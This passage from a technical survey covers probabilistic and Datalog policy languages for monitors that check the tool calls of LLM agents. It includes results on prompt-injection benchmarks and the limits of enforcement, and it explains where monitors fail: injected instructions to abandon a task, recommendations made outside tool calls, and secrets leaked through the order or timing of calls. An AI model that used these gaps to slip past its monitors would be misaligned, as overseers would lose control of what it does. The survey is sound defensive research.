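allow(A) :- fda_query(A), on_behalf_of(A, U), role(U, fda_access),
            influenced_by(A, P), approval(P), same_session(A, P).
```

Delegation needs recursion, because someone who received a permission may pass it on:

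```
authorised(P, X) :- granted(P, X).
authorised(Q, X) :- delegated(P, Q, X), authorised(P, X).
```

A delegation chain can have any length, but it has to start with a grant. If two agents delegate a permission to each other and nobody granted it to either, Datalog derives no authorisation for either agent.

Most facts in permission policies are certain because they come from login systems and databases, so a probabilistic language adds little. The main exception is approval given in free text. FORGE's airline policy, for example, requires the customer to confirm a booking in the chat, and a reply like "fine, I suppose" may or may not count as confirmation.

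### Clearance levels and taint

Military security offers two classic information-flow rules. "No read up" means that an agent may read only data at or below its own clearance. "No write down" means that it may write only to recipients whose clearance is at least as high as its own. With levels as numbers, both fit in Datalog with comparisons:

```
deny(A) :- reads(A, F), level(F, L), clearance(agent, C), L > C.
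deny(A) :- emails(A, R), clearance(R, D), clearance(agent, C), D < C.
```

Palumbo and colleagues tested these rules on the agent that had leaked the merger plans. When the agent had top-secret clearance, it read the plans and tried nine times over five trials to email someone outside the company, and FORGE blocked every attempt. When it had only secret clearance, it never saw the file. But the rules are crude. The second rule compares the recipient's clearance with the agent's and ignores the content of the email, so an agent with top-secret clearance could not send an outsider a public brochure.

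A taint policy is more selective because it follows the data:

```
tainted(E) :- untrusted(E).
tainted(E) :- depends_on(E, F), tainted(F).
deny(A)    :- external_send(A), tainted(A), secret(A).
```

Here `secret` spreads along dependencies just as `tainted` does. The agent may read anything, and the monitor blocks an outgoing message only if both untrusted and secret material influenced it.

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin et al., 2026) applies the idea to agents that run shell commands. In its example, an agent uploads a harmless report, copies a sensitive inventory over the report, and then runs the same upload command again. Tether permits the first upload and blocks the second, because the copy gave the report the inventory's label. One rule handles any number of intermediate copies. Tether cannot track which bytes a program used, so if a script reads one file and then writes another,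 it treats data from the first as having flowed into the second.

### What enforcement did to the agents' work

On MALADE, the agents reached the correct answer in all 15 trials (five for each of three questions) both with and without FORGE. FORGE's enforcement raised the average trial time from 59 to 67 seconds because the agents had to obtain approvals and retry.

Enforcement with FORGE raised average success on τ²-Bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, from 74.7% to 81.5% in the airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% in the retail tasks. Palumbo and colleagues ran three models (Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) on 50 airline tasks and 114 retail tasks, four times each. Success probably rose because a blocked agent received an explanation and could correct itself. FORGE blocked calls in 68 of the 600 airline trials, and 52 of those trials still succeeded. On the airline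 tasks, GPT-5.2 improved from 63% to 77.5%, while Gemini slipped from 82.5% to 81%. However, the team had written several dozen rules for each domain, and those rules protect the same outcomes that the benchmark scores.

The picture was worse on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in the data that an agent reads while it handles banking, Slack, travel and office tasks. Palumbo and colleagues used a GPT-4o model from August 2024. In every setup shown here, the system also repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results, which by itself makes attacks less successful:

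| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated request only | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% |
| Plus a list of permitted tools | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% |
| Plus FORGE with a taint policy | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.6% |
| Plus FORGE with an argument policy | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.9% |

The taint policy comes from an earlier system called FIDES. Among other things, it blocks every consequential call once any untrusted content has entered the model's input. Many ordinary tasks require the agent to read something untrusted and then act, so the agent completed only a third of them under this policy.

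The argument policy checks where each argument of the call came from. An address must appear in the user's request or a trusted record, and the user must have asked for that kind of action. For a deletion, the policy must also authorise the particular file. If a user asks the agent to delete the largest file, the request does not name the file, so the monitor uses the file listing to determine which one is largest. But if the agent deletes that file and lists the folder again, the next file is now the largest, and the rule would authorise deleting it too. The team had to add another rule that blocks the deletion if any listing in the session shows a different file as the largest.

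Even so, the argument policy lowered ordinary task completion by 21 percentage points compared with the repeated request alone. A list of permitted tools, which a language model chose based on the user's request, lowered it by about half as much and stopped most of the attacks. Whether FORGE's extra protection is worth the larger drop in task completion depends on how much damage a successful attack can do.

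A probabilistic language could help most by reducing these losses. A taint policy blocks so much partly because it treats every possible influence as certain. A monitor that estimated how likely each influence was might let more harmless calls through, provided its estimates were good. None of these tests shows that a monitor can do this.

### Why ProbLog inherits the encodings

All the rules above work in ProbLog with at most small changes of notation. For a given set of facts, Datalog rules without negation have a least model, which is the smallest set of statements that contains the facts and everything the rules derive from them. Rules with stratified negation also have a single intended model. ProbLog, as Fierens and colleagues define it, uses this model in each possible world, so `tainted` means the same in ProbLog as in FORGE. If all the facts are certain, there is only one possible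 world, and ProbLog gives the same verdict as FORGE.

A Datalog engine evaluates a program by applying its rules repeatedly until they produce no new statements. *Beyond the Grounding Bottleneck* (2019) extends this procedure to ProbLog by attaching to each statement a formula that records which combinations of uncertain facts make it true.

Recording the facts matters for taint, because data often reaches an email by several routes. Suppose a classifier gives a document a 0.3 probability of being untrusted, and the agent used it for both a summary and some notes:

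```
0.3::untrusted(doc1).
depends_on(summary1, doc1).
depends_on(notes1, doc1).
depends_on(email1, summary1).
depends_on(email1, notes1).
```

ProbLog gives `tainted(email1)` a probability of 0.3 because both routes, through the summary and through the notes, start from the same uncertain fact. A simpler system that stored a probability with each label and treated the two routes as independent would compute 1 − 0.7², or 0.51.

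Clearance levels can be uncertain too. An annotated disjunction can express that an unlabelled file is public, internal or secret:

```
0.7::level(F, 0); 0.2::level(F, 1); 0.1::level(F, 2) :- unlabelled(F).
deny(A) :- sends(A, F, R), level(F, L), clearance(R, C), L > C.
```

With one such file attached, the probability of a violation is 0.3 for an outsider with clearance 0 and 0.1 for an employee with clearance 1. With two, it rises to 0.51 for the outsider and 0.19 for the employee.

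FORGE's rule that a denial always overrides an allow can't be applied using only the separate probabilities of `allow` and `deny`. If `allow` has a probability of 0.95 and `deny` has 0.05, the probability that the call is allowed and not denied can be anything from 0.90 to 0.95, depending on how often the two occur in the same worlds. The policy should therefore define the verdict inside the program, with a rule such as `permit(A) :- allow(A), not deny(A)`, and the monitor should query `permit`.

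### Why Markov logic does not

Suppose an operator copies the two taint rules into Markov logic as hard implications:

```
untrusted(E) implies tainted(E)
depends_on(E, F) and tainted(F) implies tainted(E)
```

If a single event is known to be trusted and depends on nothing, neither implication restricts whether it is tainted. Markov logic also has no closed-world assumption, so the event is tainted with probability 0.5.

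Longer histories make this worse. Suppose a conversation has three trusted messages, each depending on the one before. The implications require only that taint, once present, continues to the end, so it can begin at the first message, the second, the third or not at all. The last message is tainted in three of these four cases, so its probability of being tainted is 0.75. After *n* messages, the probability is *n*/(*n* + 1). In a conversation of 20 messages with no untrusted content, the last message would be tainted with a probability of about 0.95.

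A monitor that relied on this number would block too much, which is at least safe. The same flaw becomes dangerous when a policy depends on the absence of something. In the scanning policy, again written with hard implications, if no scan has run, the formulas neither require the edit to be covered nor rule it out. Three worlds satisfy them: covered and denied, covered and not denied, and not covered and denied. The probability of denial is therefore only 2/3, compared with 1/2 for a properly scanned edit, so the policy barely distinguishes between the two.

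Fierens and colleagues trace the problem to Markov logic's use of ordinary first-order logic, in which rules with variables cannot define a relation as the smallest one that satisfies them. A taint policy needs this kind of definition.

The repair, called completion, changes "if" to "if and only if", as ProbLog2 does before counting. For taint, it adds the formula "an event is tainted only if it is untrusted or depends on some tainted event". The first message in the chain meets neither condition, so it cannot be tainted. The same then holds for each later message, and the probability of taint falls to 0 throughout the chain. *Tight Logic Programs* confirms that completion gives the true transitive closure if the underlying relation contains no cycles. FORGE's event graph has no cycles because events depend only on earlier events.

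Delegation can contain cycles, and completion then fails as it did for the two synchronised folders. Under completion, two agents who delegated a permission to each other would each hold it with probability 0.5, although nobody granted it.

*Weighted Rules under the Stable Model Semantics* (Lee and Wang, 2016) distinguishes the two cases. Completion is enough for "tight" programs, in which no statement can depend on itself. Other programs also need loop formulas, each of which requires a group of mutually supporting statements to have some support from outside. For the two agents, the loop formula is "if either is authorised, someone granted the permission to at least one of them". But if ten agents can all delegate to one another, every set of two or more is a possible loop, so a single permission needs 1,013 formulas. With 20 agents, it needs more than a million. ProbLog2 avoids writing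 them all out by rewriting the rules with extra variables. An operator could do the same for Markov logic, but the policy would no longer be readable.

The word "some" also makes the completed definition longer as the number of events grows. In a session with 100 events, "depends on some tainted event" becomes a list of up to 100 alternatives for every event. *Skolemization for Weighted First-Order Model Counting* (2013) describes a way to eliminate such phrases without changing the weighted count, but cyclic rules have to be rewritten first.

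Lee and Wang's own solution is a new language, LP<sup>MLN</sup>. It keeps Markov logic's weights but gives a positive weight only to worlds in which the satisfied rules support every true statement without circular reasoning. In their example, A is a friend of B and B is a friend of C. A soft rule with weight 1 makes people likely to influence their friends, and a hard rule makes influence transitive. A influences B with probability 0.731 and C with probability 0.534, which is 0.731 squared, as expected for two independent links. Lee and Wang show that ProbLog is a special case of LP<sup>MLN</sup>. Exact inference is #P-hard (at least as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula), as it is in ordinary Markov logic.

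ProbLog is the more natural choice for policies about provenance or delegation. Markov logic can also work, but the policy author has to supply by hand what ProbLog provides automatically.

### Limits of the language

Plain Datalog has no arithmetic, so it cannot add up payments. FORGE's Datalog engine has a `sum` operation, which Palumbo and colleagues use to block further edits once an agent has changed more than 1,000 lines without a scan. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) uses counters instead. To limit how much an agent may transfer to any one recipient in a day, the monitor keeps a running total for each recipient and date, and blocks a transfer that would take the total over the cap. Each day starts a new counter, so the monitor never needs to subtract, but it needs a trusted clock.

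Some policies depend mostly on sums. *Data Flow Control* (Summers, 2026) describes an agent that prepares tax returns and may deduct at most half the cost of a business meal. The operator writes each policy as a condition on totals or counts over the database rows that contributed to a result, and the system builds the check into the query. The system handles totals and counts better than plain Datalog does, but it does not yet support recursion or negation, so it cannot express the taint or delegation rules above.

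ProbLog can do arithmetic because it extends Prolog. If the amounts and recipients are certain, a spending cap works as it does in an ordinary program. If they are uncertain, the total differs between worlds. Suppose a company caps goodwill refunds at $500, and an agent has made three refunds of $200, each of which independently has a 0.5 probability of being a goodwill refund. The total exceeds the cap only if all three are goodwill refunds, and the probability of that is 0.125. With 20 refunds, there are about a million combinations of goodwill and other refunds. If the refunds are independent, a special-purpose program can avoid listing the combinations by storing one probability for each possible total, but a general ProbLog program may not use this shortcut.

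Palumbo and colleagues note that Datalog also has no built-in notion of time, so a policy's author must compare timestamps explicitly to write a rule such as "at most five emails an hour."

Exceptions are easier. Under FORGE's airline policy, a customer can qualify for a cancellation in several ways, but never after flying part of the trip. In simplified form:

```
deny(A)     :- cancels(A, R), not eligible(R).
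deny(A)     :- cancels(A, R), partly_flown(R).
eligible(R) :- business_class(R).
eligible(R) :- booked_last_24_hours(R).
eligible(R) :- cancelled_by_airline(R).
eligible(R) :- insured(R), covered_reason(R).
```

Only `covered_reason` is semantic, because it requires interpreting the customer's reason for cancelling. Insurance covers illness and bad weather but not a change of plans. In ProbLog, a classifier's uncertainty about the reason affects the verdict only when the customer has no other ground for cancelling. For a business-class ticket, the probability of denial is 0 whatever the classifier outputs, unless the customer has already flown.

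Exceptions do cause trouble when they refer to each other. Suppose the legal department's hold on a file applies unless finance has released it, and finance's release applies unless there is a hold:

```
hold    :- not release.
release :- not hold.
```

Datalog with stratified negation and ProbLog both reject this program because it does not determine which of the two is true. Lee and Wang's language accepts it and, if both rules are hard, gives each outcome a probability of 0.5. An operator would probably prefer the error message, since the departments need to discuss this with each other.

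A more expressive language also makes policies harder to check in advance. For example, a mistake in a condition may leave a policy unable to block anything. Ray proves that no program can detect every such policy in a language with two counters that can go up, go down and be tested for zero. Two such counters can simulate any computer program, so detecting these policies would require deciding whether an arbitrary program ever halts. A monitor could still enforce a policy in this language, because it only has to run the simulation one step at a time.

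The question can be answered if counters only go up and the policy compares them only with fixed numbers. With a cap of $500, all totals above $500 are equivalent, so an analysis has to consider only 502 values: 0 to 500 and "more". If each recipient has a separate counter, analysing one recipient is also enough. This restricted language can still express login requirements, spending caps and bans on sending anything after the user revokes access. An operator may therefore be better off with a less expressive language.

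### Limits of any monitor

Other policies cannot be enforced in any language because of the limits on what a monitor can do. Ray's example is "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation". Suppose the agent proposes a payment. If the monitor blocks it, it may have stopped an agent that was about to confirm. If the monitor allows it, the money is gone, and the confirmation may never come. The monitor also can't establish a violation later, because the confirmation could always be the next step.

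A safety policy forbids something bad, and any violation happens at a definite point and cannot be undone. A liveness policy requires something good to happen eventually, so no finite history can violate it.

Ray's Theorem 1 concerns monitors that decide before each action, cannot undo anything, and have only correct predicates. A monitor is sound if it never lets a violation through, and transparent if it never interferes with a run that complies with the policy. According to the theorem, a sound and transparent monitor exists if and only if the policy is a safety policy and the monitor's rule language can recognise which histories are still free of violations.

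One direction of the proof is simple. If the monitor can recognise violation-free histories, it allows each action that keeps the history violation-free and blocks all others.

Conversely, suppose the policy is not a safety policy. Then some endless run violates it, although every finite beginning of that run could have continued in a compliant way. At each step, the history could still belong to a compliant run, so a transparent monitor must allow the next action. It therefore allows the whole run and is not sound. A sound and transparent monitor also recognises when a history goes wrong, because that is exactly where it first intervenes.

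The theorem still holds if the monitor can replace an action with a different one. Random decisions do not let the monitor enforce anything beyond safety policies either, so a probabilistic language does not expand the set of enforceable policies. The theorem assumes that the predicates are correct, and a probabilistic language can help only when they may be wrong. Ray drops this assumption in a separate analysis of fallible judges.

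Operators can often turn a liveness policy into a safety policy by changing the order of actions, for example by requiring confirmation before payment. If a delay is acceptable, they can also hold the payment in a queue until the confirmation arrives. A deadline such as "confirm within 24 hours" helps less, because although it fixes when the policy is violated, a monitor that can only block actions cannot make the agent confirm.

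The same applies to obligations in general. A monitor can at most make an obligation a condition for a later action, as FORGE does when it blocks edits until the agent runs a scan. This has no effect on an agent that stops. Tiffany and colleagues point out that an injected instruction to abandon the task produces no forbidden tool call, so their monitor does not intervene.

A monitor of tool calls also misses anything that happens outside them. In the AgentDojo setups with a repeated request, once attempts that FORGE had fully blocked were no longer counted as successes, every remaining successful attack got the agent to recommend a particular hotel in its final answer. The recommendation involved no tool call, so FORGE had nothing to check. An operator could treat the final answer as another action, but would then need a semantic predicate to judge it.

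Secrecy raises a deeper problem because a monitor observes only one run, while the strict requirement, called noninterference, compares two. It requires that outsiders observe the same behaviour from any two runs with the same public inputs but different secret ones. An email that reads "see you at ten" may be harmless, or the agent may have chosen the time to signal what was in a salary file. Distinguishing these cases requires knowing what the agent would have written if the file had been different. Ray's theorem does not cover such policies, because it assumes that each run complies or fails on its own.

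Taint approximates noninterference, but it is too strict when an agent reads a secret file and then writes something unrelated to it, and too lax when information leaks through behaviour that the policy does not restrict. Tiffany and colleagues give the timing and order of permitted calls as examples. An agent that may make five visible calls in any order can choose among 120 orders, which is enough to convey almost seven bits of a secret. Adding probabilities to taint does not correct these errors. A probability of 0.3 for `secret(email1)` is the chance that the email depends on something secret, not a measure of how much the email reveals.

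Noninterference is usually easier to achieve through system design than through rules. In one deployment, Palumbo and colleagues divided a personal assistant into four agents with separate files. Because the agents share no memory, a question from the manager's agent leaves no trace in the private agent's memory, even without a Datalog rule.

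## What happens when a written policy is turned into rules?

Most operators start with a policy in prose, such as a handbook for customer service staff. Someone then has to turn its sentences into rules, which is possible only if it is clear what would violate each sentence.

In research on agents, the written policy is often missing or unclear. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, by Yining Hong and four colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, reviews 80 benchmarks that test the safety or security of agents with tools. In 49 of them (61%), the agent receives no safety or security requirements at all. In AgentHarm, for example, an agent is supposed to refuse to forge a passport, but is never told to put safety before the user's request. Another 19 (24%) state only goals, such as refusing "anything unsafe", without explaining what is unsafe. Only seven state requirements that someone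 could verify from a record of the agent's actions, and in two of those the requirements are written separately for each task. The other five were too unclear to classify.

Unwritten expectations can also contradict each other. Hong and colleagues considered reconstructing the missing policies from the benchmarks' answer keys. In one task from a sales benchmark, the agent is expected to refuse, on privacy grounds, to judge whether a potential customer is "qualified" in light of recent discussions. In another task from that benchmark, it is expected to answer almost the same question. No single rule fits both answers, and making the rule probabilistic would not help.

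Benchmarks reflect what researchers pay attention to, and a company's handbook may be much more specific. All five benchmarks with verifiable general rules were for agents with a narrow job, and four of the five benchmarks were in customer service.

### How much of a policy can code check?

Hong and colleagues then checked whether program code could enforce each requirement in three policies without a model's judgment. They left out sentences that only gave information or did not concern the agent's behaviour.

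| Policy | Requirements | Enforceable by code |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 51 | 42 |
| CAR-bench (in-car voice assistant) | 18 | 17 |
| MedAgentBench (medical records) | 57 | 34 |
| Total | 126 | 93 (74%) |

Simple checks are enough for 95% of the enforceable requirements. The most common kind validates a tool call before it runs, for example by looking up whether a ticket belongs to the customer who wants to cancel it. Other checks restrict the format of the call, get the user's confirmation through a fixed dialogue, or replace the model's wording with a template. Only five requirements, all in the medical policy, need rules about the order of events or the flow of information.

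An operator with policies like these would rarely need Datalog's recursion, let alone probabilities. Other agents need more expressive rules. *ActPlane* (2026) covers 607 policies that an operating system can enforce on agents. Of these, 28% depend on what happened before or since another event, and 95 (16%) require tracking information from particular files. An agent that can run shell commands can move data in many more ways than an agent with 16 airline tools.

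The 74% figure is also rather uncertain. The medical policy is synthetic. A language model drafted 50 of its requirements, and an automated hazard analysis supplied another 38 without a medical expert's help. The team classified the requirements by hand and regards the result as a lower bound because it may have overlooked some techniques. However, a requirement can count as "enforceable" even if the operator doesn't yet have what the check needs. The team built only 23 of the 34 medical checks. One already existed, and the other ten required medical knowledge that the team lacked, such as the right dosage units for different drugs. In τ²-Bench, six of the 16 tools needed extra arguments, such as the customer's ID, before code could check the call.

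The team also measured whether the checks stopped agents from doing their work. In every run, the agent had the full policy in its instructions.

| Benchmark and model | Tasks with a violation, no checks | Tasks completed, no checks | Tasks completed, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| τ²-Bench airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| CAR-bench, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
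| MedAgentBench, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

Violations fell to zero with the checks, but this was guaranteed because the study counted only violations of requirements that the checks enforce. Task completion rose in all four comparisons, though only the increases on CAR-bench and MedAgentBench were statistically significant. As with FORGE, blocked agents could probably correct themselves. Each test had only 50 to 300 tasks, and the team could not afford many repetitions at about $80 per run.

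### The requirements left over

Hong and colleagues sort the remaining 33 requirements, which code probably can't enforce, into four kinds: style, "no hallucination", procedure and common sense. An operator can always write such a requirement in ProbLog by adding a predicate whose probability comes from a classifier. But this is better than an ordinary program that applies a cut-off to the classifier's score only if the verdict depends on several facts, at least one of them uncertain.

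Style requirements usually depend on just one. A medical assistant may have to remain neutral, for example:

```
deny(A) :- reply(A), not neutral(A).
```

If a classifier gives `neutral` a probability of 0.8, ProbLog gives `deny` a probability of 0.2. The rule adds no information to the classifier's output.

A ban on hallucination is more promising. τ²-Bench forbids the agent to give information that came from neither the user nor a tool. One reply can contain many claims, each of which needs support:

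```
deny(A) :- claims(A, C), not supported(C).
```

Suppose a reply makes five claims, and a classifier gives each a probability of 0.97 of being supported. A cut-off applied to each claim separately would probably let all five through. But if the claims are independent, the probability that at least one is unsupported is 1 − 0.97⁵, or about 0.14. The logic is useful for combining the probabilities, but they still have to come from the classifier.

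Part of this requirement can be checked without a classifier. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (Bouchekir, Safin and Momcilovic, 2026) describes a monitor for CAR-bench that rejects any call containing an identifier, such as a destination code, that did not appear in an earlier tool result. This prevents the agent from using identifiers it has made up.

Procedural requirements concern the order of steps. When booking a flight, the τ²-Bench agent should get the customer's details before the trip details. Both steps take place in conversation, so a classifier would have to recognise them, but the rule about their order could be exact. If there is a 0.6 probability that the customer gave their details in an early message, and an independent 0.7 probability that they gave them in a later one, the probability that the agent has them is 1 − (0.4 × 0.3), or 0.88. ProbLog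 is somewhat useful here too, because it can do this calculation. But Hong and colleagues suggest splitting the booking between sub-agents that work in sequence, which is better because the order then no longer depends on interpreting messages.

Requirements that depend on common sense are the hardest to turn into rules. One τ²-Bench rule forbids the agent to offer compensation "unless the user explicitly asks for it". Two careful reviewers who have read the whole conversation might still disagree about whether "What are you going to do about this?" counts as asking. A probability of 0.6 can express uncertainty about a fact, but here the reviewers are uncertain about what the rule means. Someone has to settle the meaning before anyone can test whether 0.6 is right. Hong and colleagues mention a blunt way to do this, by blocking compensation until the user's reply is exactly the word "compensation".

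Bouchekir and colleagues found a similar divide. Their agent succeeded in 90% of attempts at tasks that tested whether it would admit that something was unavailable, but in only 50% of attempts at tasks with ambiguous requests. (Each category had ten tasks, with three attempts at each.) Code can check that the agent asked the driver a question and received a "yes", but not whether the agent should have asked.

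### Errors in translation

Even a clear requirement has to be translated into rules, and language models now do much of this work, both for FORGE and for other monitors such as ShieldAgent. Palumbo and colleagues warn that a model may omit a clause, add a rule that the text does not support, or misstate a condition. They therefore recommend checking before deployment that every requirement has at least one rule (coverage) and that the text justifies every rule (faithfulness).

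A rule that is missing a condition can pass the coverage check, because the requirement still has a rule. If a ban on emailing secret files to outsiders loses the words "to outsiders", the monitor blocks too much, and users will soon complain. When a permission loses a condition, the monitor allows too much, and perhaps nobody notices. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, 2026) gives the example of a permission for "the assigned nurse" that becomes a permission for every nurse.

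They measured such errors in translations into Rego, the language of Open Policy Agent, a widely used policy engine. Given a single prompt, a language model left out the required condition in 60% of policies that depended on ownership and 44% of those that depended on a status. It also mistranslated 62.5% of bans. It typically set the default to "not allowed" but wrote no rule to forbid the action, so a permission elsewhere in the policy could still allow it.

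The model turned 15.3% of 372 statements into policies that compiled, met a style checker's standards and passed tests of both permitted and forbidden requests. This rose to 50.3% when the model first had to extract the subject, action, resource and conditions, and programs then checked and repaired its output. Both figures understate how well the model translated the statements, because policies that failed only the style check were counted as failures.

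Tests can mislead in the other direction, since a policy that refuses everything would pass every test in which the right answer is to refuse. In *Prose2Policy (P2P)* (2026), which describes an earlier system by the same two people, the policies passed 98.9% of these negative tests but only 82.2% of positive ones.

Compiling is an even weaker test of a translation, because a rule can compile and still name the wrong file. A language model translated all 607 policies in *ActPlane* into rules that compiled, at about three cents per policy.

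In *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs*, Habib, Zhang and Haider (2026) looked for errors of meaning. In their system, a language model fills in a fixed form for each sentence, with who may or may not do what, to which resource and under which condition. An ordinary program turns the forms into a policy. Another program then translates each rule back into English, and a separate call to a language model checks whether the original sentence states that rule.

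The team compared the output with 714 sentences from software requirements and counted 95.7% as faithful. Of the 31 errors, 18 recorded a permission or duty as a fact about what belongs to what, seven gave an obligation the wrong trigger and four dropped a condition. The back-translation and a few simple checks flagged 75 sentences for human review and caught 26 of the errors. Three of the five missed errors were dropped conditions.

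An error rate of 4.3% per sentence still means about two errors in a policy of 50 sentences. The team counted a translation as "faithful" even if it had minor problems, such as a resource name that was a little too general, and only 77% of the translations had no problem at all. In access control, an overly general name may not be minor, because permission to see "appointments" covers more than permission to see "upcoming appointments".

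Some languages allow a stricter check. Cedar, an authorisation language from Amazon, has a tool that can prove whether two policies permit exactly the same requests. *AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) uses this tool to separate errors in writing a policy from errors in understanding the requirements. The system first breaks the requirements into small conditions, and a reviewer approves each one. It then uses these conditions to calculate which requests the policy must allow and which it must refuse. A language model writes the policy and revises it until Cedar's tool confirms that it meets this target.

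In 200 test cases with a known correct policy, this method produced an equivalent policy 178 times, while the same model working directly from the text did so 132 times. Three runs did not finish. The other 19 produced policies that met their targets, but the targets were wrong. Most of these targets required the policy to allow something it should have refused. The verifier could not catch these errors because it compared each policy only with its target.

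In one of the team's examples, a musician wants to let members of her band download an album. If the reviewer mistakenly approves a condition that the user's role is "band member", members of any band can download it, and no later check will catch the error. In these tests, the reviewer was a language model. A language model had also written the requirements from structured specifications, so they were clearer than most real documents.

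A translation can also be too strict. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) used language models to translate the 88-rule medical policy of Hong and colleagues into Cedar, and added some constraints from that team's code. They then replayed recordings of agents that had already worked under the hand-written checks. In ordinary tasks, where no one was attacking the agent, the new policy blocked 85 of the 86 runs that tried to change a record.

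Mondl and colleagues present this as evidence that their rules cover more of the policy, which is probably part of the explanation. Two of the rules that fired most often require the agent to identify the patient again and get confirmation before each change, which an agent in a recorded run can't go back and do. But a policy that blocked every change would have scored even higher. The team did not measure how many tasks an agent could still complete, so the result doesn't show whether the rules cover the policy well or are too strict.

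None of these systems translates written policies into a probabilistic language. The same errors could occur in such a translation, and comparing the rules would not be enough to check it, because two ProbLog programs with identical rules can give different verdicts if their probabilities differ.

### Where do the numbers on rules come from?

Policy documents rarely contain probabilities. This matters more for Markov logic, where every rule that isn't a hard constraint needs a weight, than for ProbLog, where all the rules can be certain.

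One option is to learn the weights from labelled runs. Take the small policy from earlier, with one formula for calls that are both untrusted and secret and another that sets the default. Suppose reviewers label 1,000 past tool calls. They would have denied 90 of the 100 calls that were both untrusted and secret, and 45 of the other 900. The best-fitting weights are those that reproduce these frequencies:

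```
default weight = ln(0.05 / 0.95)         = -2.94
rule weight    = ln(0.90 / 0.10) + 2.94  =  5.14
```

The default weight alone gives a 5% probability of denial. When both conditions hold, the weights add up to about 2.20, which gives 90%.

Larger policies usually have no such direct solution, so a program adjusts the weights step by step. It raises a formula's weight if the formula is true more often in the labelled runs than the current weights predict, and lowers the weight if the formula is true less often. The weights fit when the predicted and observed counts agree.

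ProbLog can also learn the probabilities on rules, but it has to deal with the hidden facts behind them. Suppose two rules could explain a violation:

```
0.3::violation(A) :- untrusted(A).
0.1::violation(A) :- secret(A).
```

If a call is both untrusted and secret, these rules give a violation a probability of 1 − (0.7 × 0.9), or 0.37. A reviewer who finds a violation can't observe which rule was responsible. The learning method that Fierens and colleagues describe calculates how probable each hidden fact is given the outcome, here 0.3/0.37 (about 0.81) for the first rule and 0.1/0.37 (about 0.27) for the second. For each rule, it averages these probabilities over all the runs in which the rule applied and uses the average as the rule's new probability. It repeats this until the rules' probabilities converge.

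Either way, the numbers reflect the labelled runs and may not match what the operator wants. In the first example, the ten untrusted and secret calls that the reviewers would have allowed may have been legitimate exceptions or mistakes. In both cases, the learned weights give such a call a 10% chance of being acceptable. If the operator intended a ban, the fix is to correct the labels or write a hard rule.

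Small samples cause the opposite problem. If the reviewers had denied all 100 calls, the best-fitting weight would be infinite, and the program would have learned a hard rule, with no exceptions. Yet if reviewers allowed 3% of such calls in the long run, they would still deny 100 in a row about one time in twenty. A common remedy is to penalise large weights, but then someone has to choose the penalty. Serious violations are also rare, so the most important rules may have the fewest examples.

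### When the number of objects changes

A Markov logic weight can also stop working when the system grows. *Domain Aware Markov Logic Networks* (Mittal, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2018) notes that most learning methods ignore the number of objects, so the learned weights often give extreme probabilities when that number changes.

*Scaling the weight parameters in Markov logic networks and relational logistic regression models* analyses a formula of the form "P implies R(x)", which has one instance for every object x. Suppose an operator wants the agent's files frozen during a security lockdown:

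```
2   lockdown implies frozen(F)
```

If nothing is known about the lockdown or the files, the probability of `lockdown` is 0.36 in a system with one file and about 0.003 in a system with ten. Each additional file gives a world with a lockdown another chance to break the rule, while a world without one automatically satisfies the rule for every file. As the number of files grows, the probability that any particular file is frozen approaches 0.5, whatever positive weight the operator chose.

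Mittal and colleagues propose dividing each weight by a factor that depends on how many connections the objects have. In their experiments on a standard problem about smoking among friends, this made predictions considerably more accurate when the number of people differed from that in training. But it doesn't fix the lockdown rule. If the factor is the number of files, ten files reduce the weight from 2 to 0.2. The probability of `lockdown` stays reasonable, at 0.28, but during a known lockdown each file is frozen with probability 0.55 instead of 0.88. That probability also approaches 0.5 as the number of files grows.

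Without scaling, that probability would stay at 0.88 however many files there are, as long as the monitor knows that there is a lockdown. Adding objects therefore does less harm when the monitor can observe a rule's conditions. It still matters when many objects contribute to one verdict, such as when each secret attachment is a separate reason to deny an email.

Scaled weights respond to the proportion of such objects instead of their number. According to *Scaling the weight parameters*, this is ideal when a model has learned from a random sample of a larger data set, but the right choice depends on the use. Scaling would usually be wrong for preventing leaks, because adding harmless attachments would make it easier to send a secret. With the earlier weights of 2 for each secret attachment and −1 for denial, an email with one secret file has a 0.73 probability of denial. If the email has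 20 attachments and the operator divides the weight of 2 by 20, the probability falls to 0.29.

A very large weight is not a safe substitute for a hard rule either. *Domain size asymptotics for Markov logic networks* (Koponen, 2025) studies a formula stating that no object is connected to two others. An operator might use a similar formula to keep agents that work for different clients apart. For a fixed number of objects, raising the weight brings the probability that no object breaks the rule as close to 1 as desired. But for any fixed weight, that probability approaches 0 as the number of objects grows, whereas a hard rule still holds.

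## Where do the probabilities of the facts come from?

A ProbLog policy can do without probabilities on its rules, but a semantic predicate needs a probability from somewhere. Before a monitor can apply a rule about personal data, some component has to read the file and supply the number in a line such as:

```
0.8::contains_personal_data(file1).
```

Grounding is the step that connects a predicate to the text, image or system state that makes it true or false. A fact's probability may come from a trained classifier, a language model's answer to a question, a record of past mistakes, or a neural network trained as part of the logic program. All of these can produce a number between 0 and 1, but ProbLog multiplies and adds whatever numbers it receives, so someone has to check that they are probabilities.

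### Classifier scores

A classifier learns from labelled files and gives each new file a score. A score of 0.8 is calibrated if about 80% of the files with that score contain personal data. Brom (2026) stresses in *Confidence Is Not a Promise* that calibration is a property of groups of decisions and doesn't guarantee anything about any single decision.

To test calibration, an operator labels a sample of files and compares the scores with the labels. Suppose 100 files score about 0.9 and 70 of them contain personal data, while another 100 score about 0.2 and 30 of them do. The gaps between the score and the actual fraction are 0.2 and 0.1. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of files, which is 0.15.

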